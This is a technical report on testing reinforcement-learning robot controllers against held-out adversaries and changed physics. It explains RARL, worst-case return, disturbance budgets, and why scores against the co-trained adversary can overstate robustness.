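# Testing a learned controller against adversaries and disturbances it did not train with

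## What a learned controller, a disturbance and an adversary are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts and receives a score for the result, and a training algorithm then changes the program so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. Engineers use this method to make controllers, which are programs that read a machine's sensors many times a second and send commands to its motors. Much of the training takes place in simulation because practice on a real robot is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. No simulation matches the real machine exactly, so a controller that makes a robot walk well in simulation can let it fall on a slippery floor or under a slightly heavier load than the controller trained with.

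One response is to train the controller together with an adversary, a second learner that disturbs the controller and earns reward whenever the controller does badly. The controller's score against this adversary is then the most convenient measure of its robustness, meaning how well its performance holds up when conditions differ from those of training. The score can overstate robustness, so an evaluator needs other tests. One simulated robot is enough to introduce most of the few terms these tests share.

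### The Hopper: policy, episode, return and seed

The Hopper is a one-legged figure that moves in a plane, and researchers have used it as a standard test for years. It has four body parts (torso, thigh, leg and foot) and three hinges, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation page, *Hopper*. At each step, which lasts 0.008 seconds, the controller receives eleven numbers (the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities) and returns a torque between −1 and 1 for each hinge. The reward for a step is the Hopper's forward speed in metres per second, plus 1 if it is still upright, minus a thousandth of the sum of the squared torques.

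An episode is one attempt from start to finish. It ends early if the torso sinks to 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), and otherwise after 1,000 steps, which is eight seconds of simulated time. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. A low return on this task nearly always means the Hopper fell. In a hypothetical example, a Hopper that stays up for all 1,000 steps at 2 metres per second would get a return of 1,000 × (1 + 2) = 3,000, minus at most 3 for its torques, while one that moves at the same speed but falls after 200 steps would get about 600.

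A policy is a rule that turns observations into actions. Its adjustable parameters are usually the weights of a neural network. In the notation of OpenAI's introductory guide *Part 1*, π is a policy and J(π) is its expected return, the average over all random outcomes. Returns vary even in a fixed simulator, because each Hopper episode starts from a slightly different position and many policies choose their actions partly at random. An evaluator therefore estimates J(π) by averaging the returns from many episodes. Some papers also discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1.

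In this report, "controller" means the learned policy under test, which papers also call the protagonist, the agent or the victim. The policy is frozen when training has stopped and its parameters can no longer change. The controller must be frozen in every test, because further learning would change the policy being tested.

Chance affects training too. The initial weights, starting positions and exploratory actions come from a random-number generator, and a number called the seed determines its output. *GzDRL* (2026), which presents a training framework built on the Gazebo robot simulator, compares five runs of a hovering task under a single seed with five runs under different seeds. The runs that shared a seed saved policies with identical parameters. With different seeds, no saved policies matched, and the standard deviation of the final return was about 7 per cent of its mean.

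On the Hopper the spread can be much wider. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) lists returns of 2,441.5, 1,740.7 and 3,242.8 for one training program run with three seeds for a million steps each. Another program in the same table returned 3,575.1, 3,444.4 and 3,556.9, so the spread depends on the training method as well as the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs with identical settings on HalfCheetah, a two-legged simulated robot, split into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups differed by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.0016). Two runs that differ only in seed produce different controllers, so a good test result for one is weak evidence about the other.

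### Modelling errors as the moves of an opponent

A disturbance is any outside change to forces, actions, sensor readings or physics that the controller did not choose. A push is an obvious case. A wrong friction coefficient in the simulator looks like something else, yet control theory treats the two alike, and a line of algebra shows why. Let f(s, a) be the next state that the simulator predicts from state s and action a, and let g(s, a) be the state that the real machine reaches. Define w = g(s, a) − f(s, a). Then

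g(s, a) = f(s, a) + w,

and the real machine moves exactly as the simulated one would if something had added w at every step. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of friction: a floor with more friction than the simulator assumed acts like extra forces at the points of contact, directed against the motion.

Such a w is not noise. If a pendulum is heavier than the model assumes, it is heavier at every moment, and the resulting errors hang together over time. Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, made this point in 2000: independent Gaussian noise, the usual stand-in for the unknown, may be the wrong model of a modelling error. They turned instead to H-infinity control, a branch of control engineering that plans for the worst disturbance. Its central quantity, which Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*,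 write out for discrete time steps, is the largest ratio that any non-zero disturbance can achieve:

‖T‖² = sup over w of ( Σ ‖y‖² / Σ ‖w‖² ).

Here y is the output the engineer wants to keep small, such as the deviation from upright, w is the disturbance, and both sums run over time. A theorem guarantees that if ‖T‖ is at most γ, the system stays stable under every stable modelling error whose gain, from y back to w, is below 1/γ. With γ = 2, for instance, the system tolerates any stable error with a gain below 0.5, and the engineer doesn't need to know which error it is.

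Keeping the worst ratio small amounts to playing a game against an opponent who picks w. Morimoto and Doya built that game into reinforcement learning, with an "actor" that learned the control and a "disturber" that learned the worst disturbance, and tested it on swinging up a pendulum. Both their controller and an ordinary one learned with a weight of 1 kilogram and a friction coefficient of 0.01. When the weight was raised to 3 kilograms and the coefficient to 0.3, the robust controller still swung the pendulum up, but the ordinary one could not. At the original weight, the robust controller needed more swings than the ordinary one. A single pendulum and a single changed setting are weak evidence, but the experiment has the form of a proper test because neither controller had practised on the heavier pendulum.

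### The zero-sum game and the worst-case return

Write π for the controller, ν for the adversary, and J(π, ν) for the controller's expected return while that adversary disturbs it. At each step both policies receive the state. The controller outputs its torques, the adversary outputs its disturbance, and the simulator computes the next state and a reward r. The controller receives r and the adversary −r. Because the two always add up to zero, this is a zero-sum game, and robust training aims at

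max over π of min over ν of J(π, ν).

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) restates the result that the game has an equilibrium if its states and actions are finite in number. An equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither side gains by changing alone. The Hopper's states and actions are continuous, so this result does not cover it. When the policies are neural networks, the equilibrium can be prohibitively hard to find, according to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023). A training run therefore produces two policies without guaranteeing that either is the best response to the other.

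The game also needs a limit on the adversary, since a large enough force will knock down any robot. The disturbance budget is that limit: a maximum force, for example, or a maximum sensor error. Call it ε, and let N(ε) be the set of all adversaries that respect it. The worst-case return of a frozen controller is then

W(π, ε) = min over ν in N(ε) of J(π, ν),

the lowest expected return that any permitted adversary can force on it. The partner from training does not appear in the definition. A larger budget can lower W or leave it unchanged but never raise it, because every adversary that respects a small limit also respects a larger one; *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), where the adversary alters the controller's actions by at most ε, accordingly treats a larger ε as a stronger adversary. A worst-case return without its budget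 means nothing.

An evaluator cannot try every adversary in N(ε), and trying a few gives only an upper limit on W. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reports results that show how much the measured return can depend on the adversary. Its Hopper controllers with no robust training had an average return of 3,081 when undisturbed. At a fixed budget of 0.075, random disturbances reduced the average to 2,923, while five attacks reduced it to 2,035, 1,763, 823, 756 and 79. The worst-case return is therefore at most 79, allowing for sampling error, but an evaluator who tested only random disturbances would have estimated it at about 2,900.

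### How RARL trains the two policies

Pinto and colleagues called their method Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning, or RARL, and much of the later work on adversarial training starts from it. RARL does not solve the game directly. It improves one policy at a time:

1. Give the controller and the adversary random initial parameters.
2. Hold the adversary fixed. Run a batch of episodes with both policies active, keep the controller's actions and rewards, and update the controller so that its return rises. Repeat this a set number of times.
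3. Hold the controller fixed. Run new episodes, keep the adversary's actions and its rewards (the same numbers with the sign reversed), and update the adversary so that the controller's return falls. Repeat this too a set number of times.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

Pinto and colleagues used 500 rounds for the Hopper. Both policies were small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, and both were updated with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a standard learning algorithm of the time. Step 3 is needed because, as they remark, a controller that practised against one unchanging adversary could overfit to it. The co-trained adversary is the adversary at the end of the run.

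The experimenters chose where the adversary could push based on each robot's weak points. On the Hopper, it applies a two-dimensional force to the foot. On HalfCheetah, it outputs six numbers, which specify a two-dimensional force on the torso and on each of the two feet. The controller can only turn the robot's joints. After training, the Hopper's adversary pushed horizontally against the motion while the foot was in the air. Once the foot touched the ground, the adversary countered gravity and reduced the foot's grip.

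In RARL, the budget is a limit on the size of the adversary's force. In Pinto's published code for the environments, the user sets it with a single command, and the example for the inverted pendulum uses 6. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training. Raising it makes the controller practise on progressively worse cases, which the RARL paper relates to conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst given fraction of outcomes. Setting it too high makes learning unstable, and this remained a problem in later work. In a review of that work, Lee and Lee report that the adversary can learn faster than the controller and then produce disturbances so aggressive that training breaks down.

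### What the 2017 paper tested

Pinto and colleagues tested their RARL controllers under conditions other than the co-trained adversary, starting with no disturbance at all. For each task they trained 50 policies with RARL, using different seeds, and 50 with plain TRPO for comparison. On the Hopper, the best RARL controller scored 3,590 and the best plain one 3,614, which is nearly the same, but across all 50 policies RARL had a higher mean and far less variation between runs. On HalfCheetah, the best RARL controller scored 5,444 and the best plain one 5,093.

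For its next test, "Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (RARL) froze each controller and then trained an adversary against it. This treats both methods alike, since plain TRPO trains without an adversary and so has no adversary's score to report. The paper plotted the controllers' returns from worst to best, and the RARL controllers did better. It attributes this to their having trained on "similar adversaries", which limits the result, because an adversary that could interfere in other ways might have found other weaknesses.

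The next tests left the adversary out and changed the physics. The controllers had trained with a torso mass of 3.53 on Hopper and 6.36 on HalfCheetah. One test varied this mass, on HalfCheetah from about 3 to about 8, another varied friction, and a third varied both. The plain controllers lost much of their return when friction moved away from its training value, and the RARL controllers lost less. When mass and friction changed together, the RARL controllers did better for most combinations. These results support the idea borrowed from H-infinity control more directly than the adversarial test does, because the RARL adversary had only applied forces, while these tests changed mass and friction.

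Later comparisons were less favourable to RARL. *RRLS* (2024), a benchmark suite for robust reinforcement learning, compared it with domain randomisation, which varies the physics at random during training and has no adversary. Both had better worst-case scores than a learner without robust training. Domain randomisation beat RARL on Ant and HumanoidStandup, but RARL did better on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker.

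A frozen controller can face several kinds of opponent, if the word may include impersonal ones:

- random disturbances, such as pushes whose size and direction come from a random-number generator;
- changed physics, such as a heavier torso or a smoother floor;
- the co-trained adversary, which learned alongside the controller in the same run;
- adversary checkpoints, meaning saved and frozen copies of adversaries, from other training runs or from whole populations of adversaries;
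- a new adversary that starts from scratch and trains against the frozen controller;
- league opponents that had no part in its training, from a pool of policies that often includes past copies of the learner.

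## Why a score against the co-trained adversary can overstate robustness

The co-trained adversary is one of many that the disturbance budget permits, so the controller's score against it is at least the worst-case return and can be much higher.

### Every test gives an upper bound

By the definition of the worst-case return, every adversary ν that respects the budget ε satisfies

J(π, ν) ≥ W(π, ε).

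Random pushes, an adversary from another run and the co-trained adversary each give only an upper bound on W. *Adversarial Policies* (2019), a study of trained opponents in simulated robot games, makes the same argument from the attacker's side, saying that training an adversary gives a lower bound on how far a worst-case opponent could exploit the policy.

Write ν_co for the co-trained adversary. The overstatement is

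O = J(π, ν_co) − W(π, ε),

which is never negative. An evaluator doesn't know W and so can't compute O, but can bound it. Suppose the evaluator runs the controller against several held-out adversaries with the same budget, and let m be the lowest return among them. Since m ≥ W,

J(π, ν_co) − m ≤ O.

In an invented example, a controller has an average return of 3,200 against its co-trained adversary and 2,900, 2,100 and 1,400 against three held-out ones. The overstatement O is then at least 3,200 − 1,400 = 1,800, and a harsher adversary could only raise this bound. If the lowest held-out return were 3,400, the difference would be −200, which adds no information because O cannot be negative. The lowest of several noisy averages tends to be too low, which makes the difference too large, so the evaluator should rerun the harshest adversary on fresh episodes before reporting the difference.

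Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) report an example in *PATROL*, measured by win rate instead of return. They compare PATROL, their method for training policies in two-player games, with self-play, the usual method, in which a policy learns by playing against itself or a partner that learns with it. In Kick-And-Defend, a game for two simulated robots with different tasks, the self-play policy for the second robot won 54 per cent of its games against its own training partner but 14 per cent against a first robot trained by PATROL. The score against the training partner therefore overstated robustness by at least 40 percentage points, averaged over four runs.

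### A game with two winds

A small invented game, in which a robot has to keep its balance in a side wind, shows the whole mechanism. The controller chooses a lean c of −1, 0 or +1, the adversary chooses a wind w of −1 or +1, and the return is 10 − 4(c − w)².

| Lean c | Return in wind −1 | Return in wind +1 | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10 | −6 | −6 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| +1 | −6 | 10 | −6 |

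Leaning into a known wind scores 10, but the same lean scores −6 if the wind blows the opposite way. Standing upright scores 6 whatever the wind does, so it is the robust choice. Suppose the controller and the wind train in turn, as in RARL, each choosing its best response to the other's last move. The wind starts at +1.

1. The controller leans +1 and the score is 10.
2. The adversary switches the wind to −1 and the score is −6.
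3. The controller leans −1 and the score is 10.
4. The adversary switches the wind back to +1 and the score is −6.

The next turn repeats step 1, so the run cycles forever and never reaches the upright lean. The score against the co-trained adversary depends on whose turn came last, even though the controller is equally fragile in both cases. After the controller's turn, the score is 10, which overstates the controller's worst-case score by 16. After the adversary's turn, it is −6, which is the correct worst-case score because the adversary has just found the best response to that controller.

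Ranking controllers by this score can also put the less robust one first. Suppose a second controller trains with the wind direction set by a coin toss at the start of each episode. Leaning either way then earns 2 on average and standing upright earns 6, so this controller learns to stand upright and gets a training score of 6. The leaning controller ranks higher with a training score of 10, even though its worst-case return is −6 and the upright controller's is 6.

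The controller swings more when it makes a full best response each turn than when it makes small changes. If it could lean by any amount but changed its lean by only 0.1 per turn, it would sway close to upright. At a lean of 0.1, it would earn 6.76 in the wind it had just trained in and 5.16 in the opposite wind, so the first score would overstate its robustness by 1.6. Longer turns let the controller move further towards a lean that suits only one wind.

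The same problem occurs in larger games. Guo and colleagues derived the cycle in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. They then ran ten rounds of alternating retraining on four games, including the football-like You-Shall-Not-Pass and the strategy game StarCraft II, and none settled on a fixed pair of policies. The problem has persisted despite several attempts to remove it. In *UACER*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a controller that keeps reacting to an adversary that changes before the controller's policy has converged. They cite earlier work that found the problem even in linear-quadratic control, one of the simplest settings in control theory.

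### Why one fixed wind is not an equilibrium

If the controller must commit first, the best return it can guarantee is 6, by standing upright. This is the max-min value. If the adversary must commit first to a single wind, the controller leans into it and earns 10, the min-max value. An equilibrium of fixed choices would require these values to be equal, so none exists here. The table shows that the adversary does better against a leaning controller by reversing the wind, and that an upright controller does better against a fixed wind by leaning into it.

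The game has an equilibrium once the adversary can choose the wind at random. If the adversary chooses wind +1 with probability p, a lean of +1 earns 16p − 6 on average, which is no more than the 6 earned by staying upright when p is at most 0.75. By symmetry, a lean of −1 earns no more than 6 when p is at least 0.25. An upright controller and any p from 0.25 to 0.75 therefore form an equilibrium with a value of 6.

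Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) introduced the wind example in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*. Their robot walks east while the adversary supplies wind from the north or south. They argued that the general problem is a search over distributions of policies, whereas most earlier work looked for one controller and one adversary.

The controller needs to prepare for a strong wind that keeps one direction for a whole episode but may come from either side. An adversary with the usual random policy for continuous control does not produce such a wind, because it draws each action from a Gaussian distribution around a mean. If the spread is small, the controller can cancel the mean. If it is large, the gusts average out over an episode and the controller learns to expect that. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore trained against several adversaries and drew one at random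 for each episode.

### An undertrained adversary

An adversary that has learned little does little harm, so the controller's return against it is high whether or not the controller is robust. Vinitsky and colleagues warned of this, and also that a low return may reflect a weak controller rather than a strong adversary. In their own method, they held the total number of simulated steps constant, so adding adversaries gave each one less training. On the Hopper, returns under changed physics rose as the number of adversaries increased to three, then generally declined as more were added. They suspected that the controller was learning to exploit undertrained adversaries, but they did not establish this.

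Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, removed this possible cause by giving every opponent as many training steps as the controller. Larger populations, of up to 80 opponents, then generally made the controller harder to exploit in Laser Tag, a grid game. Using more than two opponents helped little in Simple Push, a game with few sensible strategies.

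More steps do not guarantee a strong adversary either, because its strength also depends on settings such as the learning rate. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) studied adversaries that falsify sensor readings and found that the settings that produced the strongest adversaries against one controller were often ineffective against another. They trained 2,328 adversaries per controller, compared with the 30 to 200 typical of earlier work. A co-trained adversary usually has only one combination of settings, which may have been tuned for a different controller.

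If the training record shows that the return hardly changes when the evaluator switches the adversary off, the adversary may be too weak. A robust controller would produce the same record, so the evaluator also needs to freeze the controller and keep training its co-trained adversary. If the return then falls from a hypothetical 3,100 to 1,900, the adversary had stopped training too early. If it stays at 3,100, the result is less conclusive, because an adversary with bad settings may not improve however long it trains, and may even get worse. In the Laser Tag experiments, adversaries that trained against frozen self-play controllers got worse on average after 20 million steps.

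### Specialisation to one adversary's habits

A strong adversary can still produce only a narrow range of disturbances. In any given state, a deterministic adversary always applies the same disturbance, a. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that the controller can therefore rely on never meeting −a in that state, even though the disturbance budget permits it. They swapped adversaries between training runs and found that controllers trained against a single adversary did far worse against adversaries from other runs than against their own. They called the training reward "deceptive".

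The extreme case is a training adversary that does not learn. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated three drones with nets chasing a fourth. One team of pursuers trained only against a scripted evader, which steers away from pursuers and walls by a fixed rule. The team caught this evader in 65.2 per cent of 10,000 episodes. It caught an evader that had trained against a varied pool of pursuers in only 3.5 per cent of episodes, and a pursuer crashed in 84.3 per cent. The score against the scripted evader was therefore a poor guide to performance against a harder opponent, although the learned evader also flies better, so the drop does not measure specialisation alone.

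One sign of specialisation is that the controller does better with the adversary than without it. In the wind game, a controller that leans +1 earns 10 in the wind it trained with but only 6 in still air (w = 0). Vinitsky and colleagues describe the same effect for their walking robot, which keeps pushing against the wind after the wind has stopped and may lose its balance. The evaluator can also reverse the sign of everything the co-trained adversary outputs, which takes almost no extra work and stays within the budget if the limits are symmetric. In the wind game, this lowers the leaning controller's score from 10 to −6.

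### Forgetting earlier adversaries

Sometimes the controller did learn to cope with a disturbance but lost the ability while training against later ones. Alternating training does not prevent this. A new controller may beat the latest adversary, which beat the previous controller, which beat an earlier adversary. As Guo and colleagues note, the new controller can still lose to that earlier adversary, just as in rock-paper-scissors.

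Gavin and Bronz tried to prevent forgetting by keeping frozen copies of past opponents. Half of the episodes used the latest opponent, and the other half drew from the pool with a preference for opponents that the learner found hard. They compared this with self-play against the latest opponent only:

| Pursuers trained against | Caught the self-play evader | Caught the pool-trained evader |
|---|---|---|
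| The latest evader only | 50.9% | 22.5% |
| The latest evader and the pool | 93.3% | 88.4% |

The catch rate of pursuers trained without the pool fell by more than half when they faced the pool-trained evader. This drop can't be attributed to forgetting alone, because a pool also supplies more varied and more difficult opponents. Gavin and Bronz add that one evader has few ways to escape three pursuers, which probably reduced the effect.

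To find forgetting, an evaluator needs adversary checkpoints from the controller's own run. The inequality J ≥ W holds for these adversaries too, although they are not held out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the round-100 controller earned 2,800 against the round-100 adversary. The final controller earns 3,000 against the final adversary but only 900 against the round-100 adversary. It has forgotten how to handle the earlier adversary, and its score against the final one overstates its robustness by at least 2,100. If nobody saved the checkpoints, the training curve may still show signs of forgetting. A return that falls in every adversary turn and recovers in every controller turn, while the low points never rise, resembles the 10, −6, 10, −6 pattern in the wind game.

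### Choosing settings and checkpoints by the co-trained score

Training many controllers and keeping the one with the highest co-trained score adds a different kind of error, part of which is due to luck. Suppose 20 controllers are equally good and their measured scores have Gaussian scatter around the true value, with a standard deviation of 200. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 370 above the true value on average. Scoring the selected controller again on fresh episodes against the same adversary removes this part of the error.

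They do not remove the rest, which comes from the adversaries. A learning rate at which the adversary hardly learns raises the controller's score, so selecting settings by the highest score tends to favor that rate. Likewise, the highest-scoring saved pair in the wind game always comes from just after a controller's turn, when the overstatement is 16. To avoid this, Vinitsky and colleagues chose their settings by the mean return on simulators with changed mass and friction, then tested the chosen controllers on eight variations they had not used in the choice.

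Even careful studies still often select controllers by their adversarial scores. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests candidate controllers against 40 learned adversaries, discards the controllers that do badly, tests the rest against the full set of 2,328 adversaries, and reports the controller that does best under attack. Because each controller faces adversaries trained specifically against it, a weak co-trained adversary cannot inflate the result. But the reported score is the best of several on the same test used to select the controller, so selection can still inflate it.

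Signs that the score overstates robustness can appear in the record of the whole project, especially in how many runs and checkpoints the engineer compared. The score is suspect if the chosen checkpoint scored much higher than those just before and after it, or if the chosen configuration gave the adversary fewer updates or a lower learning rate than the rejected ones did.

### When the co-trained score is right

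In the ideal case, co-training reaches an equilibrium (π*, ν*), and the co-trained score does not overstate robustness. The adversary gains nothing by changing alone, so J(π*, ν) ≥ J(π*, ν*) for every permitted ν, and the score is the controller's worst-case return. At equilibrium, π* is also a best response to ν*, and the two conditions together give the controller the highest worst-case return available. The score's accuracy depends only on the adversary being a best response to the controller, so the −6 in the wind game was accurate even though the controller was bad.

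At an approximate equilibrium, no change of adversary can lower the return by more than some small δ, so the score overstates robustness by at most δ. PATROL is designed to reach such a point, and Guo and colleagues claim to prove that it converges there in the limit of long training. The method trains K pairs of policies. In each iteration, it finds each policy's harshest opponent among the K on the other side and updates the policy against that opponent. At the end, it plays all the policies against each other and keeps the strongest on each side.

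The proof requires the expected return to be a smooth function of the policies and a neural network to estimate it accurately, since any error in the estimate widens δ. It also requires the size of each update to stay below a limit proportional to the remaining gap between the min-max and max-min estimates, and K to be large enough that the K opponents include the harshest one possible. The main experiments used K = 2. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the first player's win rate against one fixed self-play opponent was 33 per cent with K = 1, 42 with K = 2 and 44 with K = 3. A third pair appears to have added little strength against that opponent, but this is not evidence that two or three opponents include the harshest one possible.

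One step of the proof also looks doubtful. It takes an inequality from a result about two successive updates and applies it to the current policy and the equilibrium policy, which can be far apart. For distant policies, the inequality is the standard condition for a return that is concave in one player's policy and convex in the other's, and the theorem was supposed to do without that condition. PATROL's claim therefore gives a reason to test its controllers but doesn't justify skipping the test.

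Training also cannot reach an equilibrium that the networks are unable to represent. PATROL found the equilibrium in matching pennies, 50 per cent heads for both players, but each policy there was just a probability. In the wind game, an adversary has to draw a direction once and keep it for the episode. A network that sees only the current state and adds fresh noise at each step cannot do this. Vinitsky and colleagues left open whether a single adversary with an additional random input would do as well as a population. If the class of adversaries is narrow, even an exact equilibrium gives the lowest return only for that class, and the budget may permit adversaries outside it. Czempin and Gleave add that training can stop at a local equilibrium, where no small change helps either side but a large one would.

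The experiments are more favourable to co-training than these objections suggest. Guo and colleagues used two attack methods to train new adversaries against frozen PATROL policies. On average, the new adversaries won less often than the original training opponent, whereas those trained against self-play policies generally won more often. The training record can also indicate whether a controller will withstand new adversaries. *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) reports, from a handful of seeds, that controllers which had visibly become more robust during adversarial training stayed robust against new adversaries, while those that had not remained vulnerable.

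A co-trained adversary can also be stronger than a held-out one, because it trained specifically against this controller. In Kick-And-Defend, PATROL's first player won 56 per cent of its games against its own training opponent and 85 per cent against an opponent from self-play. An evaluator who kept only the 85 per cent would have overstated robustness by at least 29 percentage points. Czempin and Gleave found that in the original version of Simple Push, even new adversaries trained against the frozen controller failed to outperform its self-play partner. The co-trained score therefore belongs with the others, since the lowest score gives the tightest upper bound on the worst-case return.

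## Setting the limits on disturbances and deciding what is held out

The lowest of several scores bounds the worst-case return only if every adversary stayed within the same disturbance budget. An evaluator who sets the budget after seeing the scores can make almost any controller look robust. Before the first test, the evaluator should therefore write down the channel through which the adversary acts, the size and duration of its disturbances, what it observes, and whether it may react at each step. The evaluator must also decide which adversaries the controller will not face until the end.

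### The channel

A channel is where a disturbance enters the system. RARL's adversary pushed on the robot's body, while the adversaries that Vinitsky and colleagues trained added their own numbers to the controller's motor commands. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied adversaries that falsify sensor readings, which misleads the controller without acting directly on the robot. An adversary can also set physical parameters, and Pinto and colleagues suggested letting it suddenly change the friction or a mass. In a game, the adversary is a second player, and the rules and its own body set its budget.

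Robustness to disturbances in one channel is weak evidence of robustness in another. While the Hopper is in the air, no torque at its hinges can change the path of its centre of mass, but a push on the torso can. An adversary that only adds to the motor commands therefore cannot reproduce such a push. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their adversaries could represent only a restricted class of changes to the robot's dynamics. They also suspect that the choice of channel explains why a single adversary helped less in their experiments than in RARL, where the experimenters chose where the forces acted.

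Changing the disturbance channel can reverse the ranking of training methods. Lee and Lee compared six methods on an inverted pendulum by cost, where lower is better. Training with randomised masses gave the lowest cost in the worst mass setting (11.78) but the highest under the strongest constant push (53.59).

### Size, duration and clipping

Besides a maximum force, an adversary's budget needs a limit on duration or total momentum transferred, or it must state that the adversary may push at every step. Suppose, for illustration, that an adversary may push the Hopper with at most 5 newtons. At that force, a push lasting one step of 0.008 seconds transfers 5 × 0.008 = 0.04 newton-seconds of momentum, while a push lasting the full eight seconds transfers 40 newton-seconds, a thousand times as much.

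The size of a sensor error depends on how it is measured. Zhang and colleagues allowed an error of up to 0.075 in each of the Hopper's eleven readings, 0.05 on the two-legged Walker2d, and 0.15 on Ant and HalfCheetah. If all eleven Hopper errors are at their limit, their combined Euclidean length is 0.075 × √11, or about 0.25. A test that limited this length to 0.075 would be much milder, even though the stated limit would be the same.

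Lee and Lee set a parameter α to 0.1 for two of the methods they compare, but α has a different meaning in each. In one method, the robot executes (1 − α)a + αw, where a is the controller's action and w is the adversary's, so the adversary's action has a weight of 0.1 at every step. In the other, the adversary's action replaces the controller's with probability α, so the adversary has full control in about a tenth of the steps.

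Vinitsky and colleagues describe a smaller detail that could have spoiled their experiment. Their simulated robots move according to

s_{k+1} = s_k + f(s_k, a_k + a_k^adv) Δt,

where a_k is the controller's action and a_k^adv the adversary's. It is standard to clip actions, which means replacing any value outside a permitted range with the nearest limit. They clipped the controller's action to [−1, 1] and the adversary's to [−0.25, 0.25], each separately, and then added them.

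If they had clipped only the sum, to [−1, 1], and the controller had output 1.5, the adversary could have moved the sum anywhere between 1.25 and 1.75, and clipping would have turned all of these values into 1. A controller could avoid the adversary's effect this way whenever a full-strength command suited the task, and its score would overstate its robustness. With separate clipping, the 1.5 becomes 1 and the joint receives between 0.75 and 1.25, so the adversary always has an effect. Some simulators clip motor commands themselves, so it is worth logging the torque that actually reaches the joint.

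### What the adversary sees and when it may act

On the inverted pendulum, RARL's adversary learned to push a tilted pole further in the direction of its tilt, which it could do only because it observed the pole at every step. Vinitsky and colleagues gave their adversaries everything the controller observes, including the controller's previous action. In the sensor-error experiments, the adversary observes the true state, while the controller gets only the falsified one.

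An adversary that sees the controller's current action before choosing its own is even stronger. In the wind game, suppose the controller tosses a coin to lean −1 or +1. If the adversary must choose the wind without seeing the lean, the controller earns 10 half the time and −6 half the time, an average of 2. An adversary that sees the lean first picks the opposite wind, so the controller always earns −6.

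At the other extreme, the adversary can't react at all. Lee and Lee tested their controllers with a push that stayed constant for the whole episode, and they point out that this is not a worst-case evaluation because they did not optimise the push against the controller. An adversary that can react can also ignore what it observes, so letting it observe more or act more often can lower the worst-case return but cannot raise it.

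### Checking that the task is still possible

Pinto and colleagues noted that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the controller from doing its task. Every controller scores badly against such an adversary, so the evaluator can't tell which is better. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that enters an extreme snowstorm at high speed. The car loses its grip under every driving policy, so all policies have the same worst-case score, including those that would crash in good weather.

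Training against impossible conditions is also harmful. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid world in which an agent searches for a hidden goal on a platform surrounded by lava. The agent loses 1 point for each step that doesn't reach the goal. If it steps into the lava, it loses 15 points and the episode ends. The adversary learned to put the goal in the lava every time, so the agent learned to jump in at once rather than lose points searching.

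Their remedy starts from a definition. Let θ be one setting of the disturbance, and let λ be the lowest return that the evaluator would still count as doing the task. The setting is λ-feasible if

max over π of J(π, θ) ≥ λ,

that is, if some controller trained for this setting alone could reach λ. An evaluator can check it as follows:

1. Choose λ before looking at any result of the controller under test.
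2. Freeze one setting, or one adversary, at the full budget.
3. Train a fresh specialist controller against it, with several seeds.
4. Run the best specialist on new episodes. If its average return reaches λ, the setting is feasible.

Lanier and colleagues ran a version of this check on the Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The adversary set the two parameters of a probability distribution, from which the simulator drew a horizontal force on the torso at every step. They tried 11 values of each parameter and trained seven specialists per combination, for a total of 847 training runs per robot. For the Hopper, they used thresholds of 200, 400 and 600.

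They averaged the seven specialists' returns, which can reject feasible settings. In a deterministic system, as So and colleagues explain, one success proves that a setting is feasible, but a failure may only mean that the policy was poor. Suppose that six specialists earn 300 and the seventh earns 900. The average is 386, which is below a threshold of 600, although the seventh specialist's return shows that 600 is achievable. Step 4 therefore uses the best specialist, and the new episodes remove the effect of luck in picking it.

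The specialist should have the same sensors and memory as the controller under test. In a grid-world example from Zhang and colleagues, the adversary can shift the agent's reported position by one cell. The policy that is best without an adversary then repeatedly runs into a trap. A policy that remembers past observations, computed for the same adversary, gets a nearly perfect score. This shows that the setting is feasible for a controller with memory, but it is little evidence about a controller without memory.

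The check finds budgets under which no controller can succeed, but a budget can pass in every setting separately and still be too much for any single controller. In the wind game, each wind is feasible at λ = 8 because a controller that leans into it scores 10, but no single controller can guarantee more than 6 against both winds.

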